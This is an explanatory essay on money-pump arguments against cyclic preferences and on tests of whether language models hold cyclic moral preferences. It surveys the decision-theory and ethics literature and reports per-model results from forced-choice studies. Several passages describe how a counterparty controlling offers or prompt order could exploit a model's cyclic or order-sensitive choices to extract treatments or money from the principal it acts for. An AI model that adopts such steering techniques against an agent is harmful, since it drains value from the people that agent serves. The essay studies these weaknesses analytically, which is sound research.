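# Money-pump tests of cyclic moral preferences in language models

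## Cyclic preferences and the money pump

A money pump is a sequence of offers, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent with the option it started with, minus a cost. The idea comes from decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should fit together given what it wants and believes. Decision theorists use it to argue against cyclic preferences, such as ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A.

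This old argument now matters in practice because people let large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, negotiate, invest and weigh moral considerations on their behalf. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, warn that if a model's choices cycle, the party it bargains with could use a money pump to extract wealth from the person or body the model acts for. They studied investment portfolios. When the options are moral, the model could give up something other than money in each swap, such as one medical treatment out of a hundred.

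### Preferences that run in a circle

An agent strictly prefers A to B when it ranks A above B, rather than ranking them equally or declining to compare them. Decision theorists usually define strict preference using a weaker relation, "at least as good as". The agent strictly prefers A to B if it considers A at least as good as B but doesn't consider B at least as good as A. If it considers each at least as good as the other, it is indifferent.

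Preferences are transitive if an agent who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, also ranks A at least as high as C. A preference cycle is a series of strict preferences that returns to its starting option, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Every such cycle violates transitivity. In this example, the first two preferences require the agent to rank A at least as high as C, but the agent strictly prefers C to A.

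Transitivity can also fail without any cycle of strict preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups may be indifferent between them and still prefer the unsweetened cup to the sweetest. So intransitive answers on a test do not necessarily contain a cycle of strict preferences.

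No assignment of numbers can represent a cycle. Suppose some function u gave higher scores to preferred options. Then u(A) > u(B), u(B) > u(C) and u(C) > u(A), which together imply u(A) > u(A), and that is impossible. Changing the scale doesn't help, because the proof uses only the order of the scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states as a theorem that, for a finite set of options, such scores exist exactly when the preferences are transitive and complete, where "complete" means that the agent can compare every pair.

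*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies this to moral judgment with an imagined military operation. Three targets have the same military value and differ only in collateral damage. Striking target A would make civilians watch enemy soldiers die, striking B would damage an ally's tanks, and striking C would destroy a religious site. Suppose a model judges A morally worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, and gives a respectable reason each time. No scale of wrongness fits all three answers, so the model cannot have reached them by comparing the targets on such a scale. Wasson and colleagues note that answers that do fit a ranking don't show that the model used one, since a process with no moral content may have produced them.

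### The professor and the department head

*Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) introduced the money pump. In its example, a department head offers Mr. S. three posts: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500, and an assistant professorship at $6,000. Each of Mr. S.'s preferences looks sensible on its own. He prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate professorship to the assistant one, because in each case the extra prestige outweighs $500. But he prefers the assistant professorship to the full one, because the $1,000 difference outweighs the difference in rank.

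The department head, who knows Mr. S.'s preferences, offers to replace the assistant post with the associate one for $25, and Mr. S. pays. He pays another $25 to exchange the associate post for the full professorship. The department head then offers to exchange the professorship for the assistant post, which Mr. S. prefers, for another fee.

Davidson and colleagues credited the money-pump example to Norman Dalkey of the Rand Corporation. Their main argument was that Mr. S. cannot choose rationally among the three posts, since whichever he takes, he prefers another. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, objects that preferences between pairs need not settle what someone prefers when all three options are available, because the wider choice may change how each one looks. If he is right, a cycle in pairwise answers doesn't show that the agent would be unable to choose rationally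 when offered all the options at once.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) gives the modern form of the story. Here the candidate already holds the full professorship. The dean sells him the assistant post, then the associate post, then the full professorship again, for $20 each. He is back where he began but $60 poorer, and the dean offers him the assistant post again.

Gustafsson then reduces the story to a single payment, which is all the argument needs. The agent starts with A and swaps it for C, then swaps C for B, both at no charge. It is then offered A−, which is just like A except that the agent has slightly less of something it cares about. The agent prefers A to A−, but it also prefers A− to B, so it accepts. It ends up with A− when it could have kept A.

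### What the argument assumes

In the standard money pump, the agent accepts any offer to trade what it holds for something it prefers. If it holds C and prefers B, it swaps C for B. The agent also chooses myopically, assessing each offer as if it were the only choice it would ever make. An agent with foresight, or one that keeps to a plan it has made, may refuse a swap that looks attractive on its own.

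The agent's preferences must also stay constant from the first offer to the last, as they do in Gustafsson's argument. Davidson and colleagues noted that Mr. S. makes his choices at different times, so each could reflect a momentary ranking that is transitive. They therefore proposed treating a preference as a disposition that lasts over a period, with particular choices as evidence for it. If Mr. S. had changed his mind about the full and assistant professorships after his first two choices, they would have withdrawn the charge of irrationality.

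The money pump also requires that small losses not reverse the agent's preferences. Gustafsson defends this with the principle that anyone who strictly prefers one option to another prefers it by some margin, and so would still prefer it after a small enough loss. Without this principle, an agent could escape the pump by never paying for anything. Running the pump for many rounds also requires that, however much the agent has already paid, she would still pay some amount for the next swap. The Stanford Encyclopedia's stamp collector, for example, pays ten cents a swap, so she has spent thirty cents when her first stamp comes back and sixty when it comes back again.

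Nothing here depends on money. Gustafsson's definition of A− needs only a certain loss on some dimension that the agent cares about, and a moral dimension will do. Take the targets from Wasson and colleagues' example and suppose the model, which prefers the less wrong strike, has a plan to hit target A. It would switch to B, then from B to C. Someone now offers a return to A with one more civilian among the onlookers. If the model still judges this less wrong than destroying the religious site, it accepts, and the plan is the original one with an extra person harmed. That is a concession in the sense that matters for moral trades: something of moral value given up as the price of a swap. (Wasson and colleagues mention the money pump in a footnote; the sequence of swaps is an illustration and not an experiment of theirs.)

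### Money pumps and Dutch books

A money pump exploits faults in an agent's preferences, while a Dutch book exploits faults in the probabilities it assigns, though people sometimes use the terms interchangeably. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, defines a Dutch book as a set of bets, bought or sold at prices the agent finds acceptable, that guarantees a net loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives about the simplest possible case of a Dutch book. An agent believes a claim to degree 0.51 and its denial also to degree 0.51. It will pay 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and 51 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is false. If a bookmaker sells it both bets, the agent spends $1.02 and collects exactly $1 whether or not the claim is true. The agent loses because its degrees of belief add up to more than one, and the bookmaker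 can sell both bets at once. The standard money pump instead requires a sequence of trades but no uncertainty, since Mr. S. knows exactly what each post pays.

A language model could have perfectly coherent probabilities and still have cyclic moral preferences. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) applies Dutch-book tests to models' degrees of belief, including whether the probability a model gives a statement fits the one it gives the statement's negation. A good result on these tests doesn't show whether the model's moral preferences are cyclic. The paper also reports that some of the apparent gain in coherence among larger models was the models becoming "more confidently degenerate", which its measure of exploitability could not distinguish from real coherence. For the same reason, resistance to money pumps is only weak evidence that a model's moral preferences are coherent.

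Philosophers mostly care about exploitation as a symptom of irrationality. Levy quotes David Lewis's point about Dutch books that cheats are rare and can be avoided, but anyone open to the trick values the same transaction in two contradictory ways. Gustafsson accordingly holds that a money-pump argument is convincing only if the agent knows the whole set-up in advance, since losing to someone who knows more need not be irrational. A principal, however, cares about the loss itself. If a model makes a chain of swaps that it had no way to foresee, that wouldn't show it to be irrational by Gustafsson's standard, but the principal would still lose money.

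### Reading a preference from a language model

In this research, saying that a model "prefers" A to B is a claim about its choices. Researchers usually collect these choices with pairwise forced-choice prompts, which show the model two options and ask it to pick one. Wasson and colleagues showed two one-sentence situations, numbered 1 and 2, and told the model to answer with only the number of the morally worse one. Buchanan and Foster showed two portfolios and asked for a single letter.

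The one-character answer is there for a reason. A language model produces text in small units called tokens. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, from which a sampling procedure then draws one token. If u(i) is the score of token i, the probability of that token is

P(i) = exp(u(i)/τ) / Σ exp(u(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. When the answer is a single token, the entire choice sits in one such calculation. Suppose only the two labels have any real chance and the score of "1" exceeds that of "2" by one unit. At temperature 1 the model answers "1" about 73% of the time. At temperature 0.5 the share rises to 88%, and at temperature 2 it falls to 62%. Temperature changes how steadily the model favours an option but never which option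 it favours.

The resulting share is the choice probability. Researchers can read it from a single query if the model's developer exposes token probabilities. Wasson and colleagues did this for five models, and in each the two labels together received at least 98% of the probability on average. They had to leave out Anthropic's Claude because it does not provide token probabilities. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the answers, as Buchanan and Foster did for proprietary models. Counting adds sampling error. If a model is evenly split between two options, the standard error from a hundred answers is five percentage points.

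A choice probability alone does not establish a strict preference, because a forced choice does not allow ties. A model with no view will still produce a number, and a probability close to one half may mean indifference. The probability also affects whether a money pump would work. If a model favours each step of a three-step cycle with probability 0.6, three independent draws all follow the cycle about 22% of the time; at 0.9, the figure is 73%. Models also sometimes favour whichever option comes first, so researchers show each pair in both orders. Wasson and colleagues switched off reasoning mode, in which a model generates intermediate working before it answers, because they could not extract token probabilities after deliberation.

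Buchanan and Foster explain how a system that runs on numerical scores could produce cyclic preferences. Within one prompt, every token has a single score, so the ranking of tokens cannot be cyclic. A cycle can appear only across prompts, because the model computes new scores for each one. Comparing A with B, B with C, and C with A takes three separate calculations, and nothing in the mechanism guarantees that their results will be consistent.

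A model's output depends on its context, which is all the text it can see when it answers. Researchers who look for cycles normally put each pair of options in a fresh context, so that no answer can influence another. Under those conditions, the disposition that Davidson and colleagues wanted to measure is very steady. Wasson and colleagues report that an identical prompt returns identical probabilities every time when the settings are fixed. A money pump, however, is a continuing conversation. By the third offer, the context contains the first two offers, the model's acceptances, and any reasons it gave for them. Even if the two options are worded exactly as they were in the pairwise test, the model is answering a different prompt, and its preference between them may have shifted.

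Experiments can test whether each premise of the money-pump argument holds when the options are moral and the agent is a language model. A model may pick B over C when asked but still decline to swap C for B. Its ranking may also change as the conversation gets longer, and a small moral concession may be enough to reverse it.

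## When a chain of moral concessions counts as a loss

An own-standards loss is a final position that the agent itself ranks below one it could have kept. If a model trades away medical treatments that its principal wanted to keep, the principal has lost something regardless of the model's preferences, but the model has an own-standards loss only if it also ranks the result below something it held earlier.

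### A grant of 100 treatments

Suppose a charity asks a model to allocate 100 treatments, and three programmes could use them. Programme A's patients score 4 on a ten-point scale of severity and have waited twelve months. B's patients score 5 and have waited eight months, and C's score 6 and have waited four. The model favours the sicker patients if the severity gap is two points or more. It treats smaller gaps as negligible and favours the patients who have waited longer. If two plans tie on both severity and waiting time, it picks the one with more treatments.

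Each of these rules sounds sensible, but together they produce a cycle. The model prefers C to A because C's patients are clearly sicker. It prefers B to C because the difference in severity is negligible and B's patients have waited longer. It prefers A to B for the same reason.

The grant starts with A. A counterparty offers to move it to C, then to B, then back to A, and takes one treatment for each swap. Write A100 for "programme A with 100 treatments", and X ≻ Y for "the model strictly prefers X to Y". The model goes round the loop and ends with a loss if all of these hold:

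- C99 ≻ A100, so it accepts the move to C.
- B98 ≻ C99, so it accepts the move to B.
- A97 ≻ B98, so it pays to return to A.
- A100 ≻ A97, so it would rather have kept what it had.

Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight*, states the same conditions for any three-step cycle. The payments must not reverse the agent's preference at any stage, and the agent must prefer its first option to the same option minus three payments. An agent that meets the second condition and completes the cycle suffers "a definite loss, from his own point of view".

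The three swaps leave the model worse off by its own preferences only if it prefers A100 to A97. Hardly anyone would rather treat 97 people than 100, but a model might rank A97 higher, perhaps because it treats the smaller number as a saving. It could then make all three swaps with transitive preferences and end up with the option it preferred. A model that chose only by the programmes' names would have cyclic preferences, but it would be indifferent between A100 and A97, so only the principal would have lost anything.

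A researcher also cannot infer that the model prefers A100 to A97 from its preferences for A100 over A99, A99 over A98 and A98 over A97. That inference assumes transitivity, which is in doubt. The researcher has to ask the model to compare A100 and A97 directly, especially because models may not consistently value more of a good thing.

The model could lose by its own standards before it gets back to A. If it stops at B98, it holds an option that its rules rank below A100, which it could have kept. This would be true even if the swaps didn't reduce the number of patients treated. But the comparison between A and B is part of the cycle, and anyone who defends the cycle will dispute how much that comparison proves, since every option in a three-step cycle is worse than one of the others and better than the other. Completing the loop avoids this dispute because A100 and A97 differ only in how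 many patients get treated, so nobody has to weigh severity against waiting to rank them.

After ten loops, the grant would be down to 70 treatments, and the last swap would require A70 ≻ B71. Gustafsson's single-payment version requires much less of the model, since only the preference for A over B has to hold despite a loss.

### What the model pays with

Gustafsson calls A−, the slightly worse copy of A, a "souring" of A. To produce a souring, the model must give up something it values consistently, so that giving it up counts as a loss at the third offer as much as at the first. What it gives up must also be separate from the options, so that losing it doesn't change what the model is choosing between. Rabinowicz builds this separation into his definition of "y minus a payment", which stands for a pair, the option y and a sum of money, and he warns readers not to take the subtraction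 literally.

Money is the easiest concession to separate from the options being compared, because taking $100 from the charity's reserves does not change programme B. But a model has no expenses of its own, so whether it treats the payment as a loss depends on how it interprets the charity's goals. If the prompt doesn't include the purpose of the reserves, the model may treat $100 as irrelevant to a decision about sick people.

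A model is more likely to care about treatments, since they are the point of the grant. However, giving up a treatment also changes the option itself. The difference between 99 and 98 treatments usually won't matter, but it can. If programme B serves a village of 99 people, B99 treats everyone and B98 leaves one person out. The model might reject B98 because that seems unfair, which has nothing to do with how it ranks the programmes.

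Deaths are a poor choice of loss to attach to a trade, even though a model may care about them more than anything else in the example. The model might refuse any trade that includes a death, and the refusal would be weak evidence about its preference between A and C. Even if it doesn't refuse every such trade, one death may be enough to reverse a mild preference. The principle that an agent prefers things by some margin guarantees only that *some* loss is small enough not to reverse the preference.

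A weakened safeguard is harder still to separate. Suppose each swap requires giving up one of three independent checks on dosage. Dropping a check matters more in a programme with a dangerous drug, and dropping the last one matters more than dropping the first. Dropping a check is also a certain loss only if the model values the check itself. If the model values only the safety of the patients whom the check might protect, it has accepted a risk of harm that may never occur.

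A principle is the least suitable thing for the model to concede in a money pump. If the model gives up "treat the sickest first" to move from A to C, it has given up its reason for making the move. Its preferences will then probably change, but the money pump requires them to stay constant. A principle also can't be divided into small amounts, so the model may have nothing left to concede at the next swap.

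Treatments are the best of these for a moral test, as long as the tester first asks the model about A100 and A97 and avoids numbers at which a programme becomes a different kind of programme. Money could serve as a check if the tester states clearly in the instructions what the charity would otherwise do with it.

### Histories, news and ties

Someone who buys a round-trip ticket for a scenic railway ends up where she started with less money, but she hasn't been cheated, because she wanted the ride. A model could similarly value going round the loop. If the treatments go out month by month, moving the grant from A to C to B and back to A gives every group a turn. A model that cares about taking turns might prefer this whole history to leaving the grant with A, even if it meant three fewer treatments. It would have no own-standards loss, because it was ranking whole histories and got the one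 it preferred.

A tester can remove most of this problem by having the model trade claims on a future allocation. Nobody receives a treatment until a fixed date, when the whole grant goes to whichever programme holds it. Nobody benefits from the intermediate stages, so the model can only be ranking final allocations, unless it values the trading itself.

A stronger version of the objection builds the history into the outcome. Gustafsson considers an agent who prefers the soured option A− to B but prefers B to "A−-when-you-could-have-kept-A". This agent could turn down the swap without giving up any of its preferences. He replies that if we could divide outcomes as finely as we liked, no sequence of choices would be irrational, because we could always justify it with a finer description. He would treat two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues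 that it requires indifference between A− and A−-when-you-could-have-kept-A.

In moral cases, though, people are often entitled to care about what happened earlier. If the model has told C's patients that the treatments are theirs, then reaching A97 by way of C breaks a promise, unlike starting with A97. A researcher who only wants to know whether the model has an own-standards loss can record the distinctions the model makes without deciding which are rational. But she should ask about them before the trading begins, because afterwards the model may describe the result in a way that makes it look fine, and she will have trouble telling whether it had that preference all along.

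A model can also suffer an own-standards loss without having cyclic preferences if it learns something new between offers. Suppose it moves the grant from A to C, learns that C's drug has just failed a trial, and pays to go back. It now has A98. It ranks A100 higher and could have kept it, so this is an own-standards loss by the definition. Yet its preferences never formed a cycle, and each decision was right given what it knew. To rule out such cases, the tester has to fix the facts at the start. Even then, an offer can itself reveal information, since a counterparty who seems very keen to acquire C may know something about it.

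Ties and incomparable options can also produce a loss without a strict cycle, even with only two programmes. Gustafsson distinguishes indifference from a "preferential gap", in which the agent prefers neither option but doesn't rank them equally either, as someone might feel about an apple and an orange. Making one option slightly worse breaks a tie but may not close a gap. If the model is indifferent between A100 and B100, taking one treatment away from B should make it prefer A. If it has a gap between them, it may also have a gap between B100 and A97. It could then swap A100 for B100, and B100 for A97, and end up three treatments short without ever accepting an option it ranks below the one it gives up.

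The model doesn't have to go along with this and could just as well keep B100, in which case the counterparty has only swapped one programme for another. Gustafsson argues that the agent should decline the first swap, because no possible outcome of accepting is better than what it has and one is worse. Ties and gaps could look the same in a forced-choice test, since both may give choice probabilities near one half. A researcher can tell them apart by removing a few treatments from one side and asking again.

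Ties can also hide a strict cycle. Suppose that, at equal numbers, the model is indifferent between B and C and between C and A, but prefers A to B strongly enough to choose A98 over B100. If one extra treatment breaks a tie, the model also prefers B100 to C99 and C99 to A98. These three preferences form a strict cycle, which a test using only equal numbers would miss.

Gustafsson uses this device to extend the money-pump argument to intransitive preferences that contain ties. He admits that inferring "a tie that any loss would break" from "a tie" relies on a special case of transitivity, so an opponent can reject the inference. For example, you might be indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and still be indifferent if the Boston trip cost a dollar. He answers that such indifference behaves like a gap, and he constructs a separate money pump for gaps.

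### Whether a moral cycle must be a mistake

The model in the example loses three treatments by its own standards. Does it follow that one of its moral preferences was wrong?

Cycles can come from ordinary ways of weighing considerations, and Rabinowicz collects several. In one, which the grant example uses, the most important consideration decides if the options differ enough on it, and otherwise a lesser one decides. His most striking case has 100 options and 100 considerations. Each consideration ranks the options in the same circular order but starts from a different place. As a result, 99 considerations favour the second option over the first, 99 favour the third over the second, and so on, until 99 favour the first over the hundredth. An agent who always follows the overwhelming majority has a cycle 100 steps long.

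Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued for something stronger, that betterness itself might run in a circle. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, sets out an example of Rachels's in which each life contains pain that is slightly milder than in the life before but lasts twice as long:

| Life | Duration of pain | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | excruciating agony |
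| 2 | 2 years | slightly milder |
| 3 | 4 years | slightly milder again |
| ... | ... | ... |
| 26 | 2²⁵ years (about 33.5 million) | a hangnail or a fading mosquito bite |

Life 1 seems better than life 2 to many people, because doubling the duration of the pain outweighs a barely noticeable reduction in its intensity. Life 2 seems better than life 3 for the same reason, and so on through life 26. But life 26 also seems better than life 1, since no amount of mild discomfort seems as bad as a year of agony. In another version by Rachels, which Carlson quotes in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, the duration increases a hundredfold at each step, so the last life contains 10⁵⁰ years of mild pain. That makes each step more convincing and the final life much harder to imagine.

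Someone with these preferences who faced life 26 would pay to exchange it for life 25, then for life 24, and so on until she had paid for a year of agony. She would then pay once more to get life 26 back.

Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, describes putting similar questions to a lecture audience of about forty. Everyone thought a slightly more intense pain was better than a slightly milder one lasting two, three or five times as long. All but one thought a very long life with sixteen mosquito bites a month was better than the same life with fifteen bites a month and two years of torture. He estimates that over 95% of the thousands of people he has asked over the years agree with each answer. He did not run a controlled survey, but the intuitions are clearly common.

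To explain how all of these judgments could be correct, Temkin contrasts two views of value. On the Internal Aspects View, how good an outcome is depends only on features of that outcome. Each outcome could then have a score, and "better" would mean "higher score", which is a transitive relation. On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors that matter, or how much they matter, can depend on which alternative the outcome is compared with. We compare lives 1 and 2 by roughly multiplying intensity by duration, but we don't compare lives 1 and 26 that way, because agony, unlike a hangnail, can wreck a life. If the relevant factors change in this way, we have no reason to expect comparisons among three outcomes to be transitive. The relevant factors also change in the model's rules for the grant, where severity decides between A and C but plays no part between A and B.

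Temkin used to conclude that "better than" is not transitive, but he now says this was too strong. He holds instead that three claims can't all be true: that "better than" is transitive, that a little less pain for much longer is worse, and that mild pain of virtually any length is better than torture. He finds all three very hard to give up, and compares himself to a juggler who must let one of several fragile balls drop but keeps catching whichever one is falling.

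One way to avoid the cycle is to accept that enough mosquito bites are worse than two years of torture, as a utilitarian who adds up all the pain would. Temkin grants that this view is consistent but thinks few people will be willing to believe it.

John Broome replies that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. As Nebel reports his view, this is a logical truth about comparatives, so it holds for "better" as it does for "taller". If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl, someone who adds that Carl is taller than Ann is wrong about someone's height or about what "taller" means. Temkin allows that people may use "better" this way, but he says another use matters more. In that use, A is better than B if there is most reason, from an impartial perspective, to rank A as more desirable, given everything relevant to comparing the two. A definition can't settle whether this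 relation is transitive, because that depends on what reasons are like.

Nebel has a reply that doesn't assume transitivity. It adds a few years of ecstasy to every life in the sequence, just enough that life 1, with its year of agony, is neither good nor bad overall. Life 4 has the same ecstasy but eight years of pain that is nearly as terrible, so it is surely bad. Anything worse than something bad must also be bad. Life 5 is supposed to be worse than life 4, so life 5 is bad, and repeating this step shows that life 26 is bad. But life 1 is supposed to be worse than life 26, so life 1 must be bad too, which contradicts the assumption that it is neither good nor bad.

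Defenders of the cycle have to say either that something can be worse than a bad thing without being bad, or that nothing is good or bad. Nebel finds both claims incredible, and argues that even Temkin's own account of betterness commits Temkin to the principle that anything worse than a bad thing is bad. Nebel would reject one of the judgments in the spectrum, though he isn't certain which. He tentatively suggests that the argument is a case of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Nebel's answer to Temkin seems better than Broome's, because Temkin can't escape it by using "better" in a different sense.

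The grant example is open to a similar criticism. The model ignores each one-point gap in severity, but two of these gaps add up to one that it treats as decisive. Gustafsson observes that we can sometimes tell apart two cups of coffee with slightly different amounts of sugar by comparing each with a third. The model could do the same. A's patients are clearly less sick than C's, while B's are not, and this is evidence that B's patients are sicker than A's. If the model took this evidence into account, it might no longer prefer A to B. The cycle would remain in the case of the hundred considerations, however, because the agent there ignores no small differences.

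Jordan Howard Sobel defends cyclic preferences without claiming that value is cyclic. *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism* (1997) separates preferences "tout court", which reflect how much the agent actually values the options and can't cycle, from pairwise preferences, which are hypothetical choices and can cycle even in a rational agent. Rabinowicz explains that pairwise preferences can cycle because an agent comparing two options supposes that one or the other will come about. This supposition differs for each pair and may change what the agent expects the options to lead to.

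Leaving aside severity and waiting, this could happen with the grant if A works best when C is also running, B when A is, and C when B is. Suppose the model has learned that when a programme is missing from the options, another donor has usually funded it. Asked to choose between A and B, it predicts that C is running and picks A. Asked about B and C, it predicts that A is running and picks B. Asked about C and A, it predicts that B is running and picks C. Its pairwise preferences form a cycle even though it hasn't made a mistake.

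Gustafsson handles cases like this by describing the options more fully. In his example, you prefer staying at home to visiting Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, but you prefer mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when you could have gone mountaineering. Staying at home is really two options, one cowardly and one not, and the cycle disappears once we separate them. It comes back only if you would also prefer mountaineering to staying at home without cowardice, and then a money pump is possible.

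A full description of the model's options includes which other programmes are running, and the model's preferences among these fully described options don't cycle either. Sobel agrees that preferences tout court can't cycle, so he and Gustafsson disagree less here than they first appear to. Anyone testing a model can fix the problem by stating in every question what will happen to the programme that isn't on offer.

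### Being exploited and being wrong

Sobel and Gustafsson disagree more sharply about whether it is the agent's fault when a money pump works. In *Money Pumps*, Sobel (2001) describes a reasonable man, George, who has cyclic preferences and decides what to do by reasoning backwards from the last offer. This protects him from one kind of pump, but another, designed by Rabinowicz, still ruins him. George would be safe if he could settle on a course of action and keep to it. Sobel considers his lack of this ability a misfortune rather than a fault.

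Gustafsson argues that cyclic preferences are themselves irrational. He holds that it is irrational to knowingly pay for something you could have kept for free, and that preferences that would force you to act irrationally in even one possible situation are irrational in every situation. He thinks it doesn't matter that you may never meet an exploiter, because whether you are rational shouldn't depend on luck. He says the argument isn't meant to show that cyclic preferences are likely to have bad effects.

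Rabinowicz accepts that agents with cyclic preferences can be exploited even if they have foresight, but resists the conclusion that they are irrational. We can judge preferences by their consequences, but also by whether the agent has good grounds for them. If each comparison is well grounded, bad consequences may not be enough to show that the preferences are irrational as a set.

He compares the agent to a married couple. The wife prefers y to x and x to z, while her husband prefers z to y. They own things in common, and each can trade without the other's agreement. A dealer can sell the wife y for x, sell the husband z for y, and then sell the wife x for z, taking a fee each time. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences, and each trade is rational for the person who makes it. Two models working from different instructions on the same grant could lose treatments in the same way.

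The best reply to the comparison is that the husband and wife lose because they disagree and neither controls the other, whereas a single agent with cyclic preferences loses even though, as Rabinowicz himself points out, it expects its later preferences to be the same as its current ones. Gustafsson seems right that this loss comes from the structure of the agent's preferences. But that doesn't tell us whether the agent had good grounds for each of them, so Rabinowicz's doubt remains unanswered.

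The dispute is about rationality, which is a separate question from whether a moral view is true. Suppose the model's answers are claims about which programme is better. If Broome is right, at least one of them is false, even if nobody offers the model a trade. If all three could be true, as the Essentially Comparative View allows, a counterparty could still use them to take three treatments. A model that always favoured the patients who least needed help would have a transitive ranking, so nobody could run a money pump on it, but its moral view would be terrible.

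As Levy's objection implies, a cycle also needn't prevent the model from choosing sensibly when it sees all the programmes at once. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "benign" if the agent can still identify an option worth choosing from the whole set, and "vicious" if it can't. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* similarly argues that there are several ways to settle which option in a spectrum is best overall, and that they don't depend on whether we accept transitivity. But a benign cycle doesn't protect the model from a money pump, because each offer presents only two options.

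Cyclic preferences also leave a model open to exploitation by someone who controls the order of the questions. Temkin describes choosing among seven cars by comparing two, discarding the loser, and comparing the winner with the next. This shortcut relies on transitivity. If the model chooses among the three programmes this way, starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B. A counterparty who sets the order can therefore get whichever programme it wants without the model giving up a single treatment.

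Suppose, finally, that the charity sees the loss and wants to repair the model's preferences. Reversing any one of them removes the cycle. If the model comes to prefer A to C, its ranking is A, B, C. If it comes to prefer C to B, the ranking is C, A, B, and if it comes to prefer B to A, the ranking is B, C, A. Each repair puts a different programme first, and the loss of three treatments gives the charity no reason to choose one repair over another. To choose, the charity would have to consider the patients again and decide how much a point of severity matters compared with four months of waiting.

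## Whether models' moral comparisons form stable cycles

To run a money pump, a counterparty needs a cycle that survives repetition, a change of layout and a growing context.

Researchers have tested repetition and layout, but comparisons made in fresh contexts can't show whether a cycle would last through a conversation.

### Sixty sets of moral comparisons

The most direct evidence comes from Wasson and colleagues. They used seven principles (physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity) from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of what people moralise about. For each principle they took six one-sentence violations of decreasing severity, as rated by people in an earlier study. The seven violations at each severity level make 21 pairs, and the model had to say which violation in each pair was morally worse.

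Every pair appeared in both orders. Five models, six severity levels and two orders gave 60 sets of 21 choice probabilities. Wasson and colleagues read these directly from the models' token probabilities, so the results have no sampling error.

A set of probabilities can be transitive in several senses, and the study used three. The most lenient, the weak utility model, requires a ranking of the seven violations such that, in every pair, the language model picks the higher-ranked one at least half the time. Thirty-six of the 60 sets met this definition. The favoured answers in those sets never form a cycle, so a counterparty who relied on them would have nothing to exploit. Each of the other 24 sets contains at least one cycle of three violations.

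The high certainty model requires the same kind of ranking, but the language model must follow it at least 90% of the time in all 21 pairs. Only eight sets passed, and six of them came from GPT-5.2. A single close call among the 21 pairs is enough to fail a set, so failure doesn't by itself show a cycle that someone could exploit. But these models rarely have firm preferences in every pair, so an exploiter who needs three firm preferences in a row will often find that one of them is weak.

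The general random utility model allows a model to hold several rankings and draw one afresh for each answer. Any single ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, since a ranking that agreed with all three would itself be cyclic. Averaging over rankings therefore gives

P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2.

A model that fits this description follows the steps of a three-step cycle at most two-thirds of the time on average. If it makes the three choices independently, it completes the cycle at most 30% of the time.

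Only 13 of the 60 sets fitted such a mixture, but failing this test doesn't show that a set has a cycle. Suppose a model picks x over y 99% of the time, y over z 99% of the time, and x over z 90% of the time. It clearly ranks them x, y, z, yet the three terms add up to 0.99 + 0.99 + 0.10 = 2.08. The one Llama 4 set that passed at the 90% level failed the mixture test. All 13 sets that fitted a mixture also had a majority ranking, so none of the 24 sets with cycles can be explained, as a whole, by a model switching between several consistent rankings.

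| Model | Sets with a majority ranking (of 12) | Sets with a ranking at the 90% level (of 12) | Sets that fit a mixture of rankings (of 12) | Severity levels with the same result in both orders (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | 4 of 30 |

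Counting failing sets makes cycles look more common than they are, because each set of seven violations contains 35 triples and fails if even one is cyclic. Wasson and colleagues list the cyclic triples in each failing set, and these total 39 out of 2,100, or about 2%. If the models had answered at random, about a quarter of the triples would have been cyclic.

### What changes when the order changes

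A model's answers can produce a majority ranking even if the model has no moral view. For example, a model might always answer "1", which selects the situation listed first. If the prompts list A before B, B before C, and A before C, its answers produce the ranking A, B, C. Swapping the two situations in every prompt reverses the ranking to C, B, A. If the prompts list A before B, B before C, and C before A, the answers form a cycle.

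At the fifth severity level, Gemini's ranking almost completely reversed when the order changed. In one order, it ranked the violations from worst to least bad as physical care, sanctity, emotional care, liberty, fairness, authority, loyalty. In the other order, the ranking was loyalty, authority, fairness, emotional care, liberty, sanctity, physical care. Gemini changed its answer on 20 of the 21 pairs. Llama 4 did the same at that level. All four of these sets are among the 36 that passed the majority test.

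Swapping the order changed the ranking or the list of cyclic triples in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In eight of these combinations, a majority ranking existed in one order but not the other. Of the 39 cyclic triples, 31 appeared in only one order.

A counterparty that writes the prompts could exploit this sensitivity. It could get Gemini to choose either violation in nearly any of those pairs by putting that violation in the favoured position. Steering a model this way through a series of swaps could still lead to an own-standards loss, provided the model preferred 100 treatments to 97, however it ranked the programmes. But the layout would have caused the loss, so repairing the model's moral preferences wouldn't prevent it.

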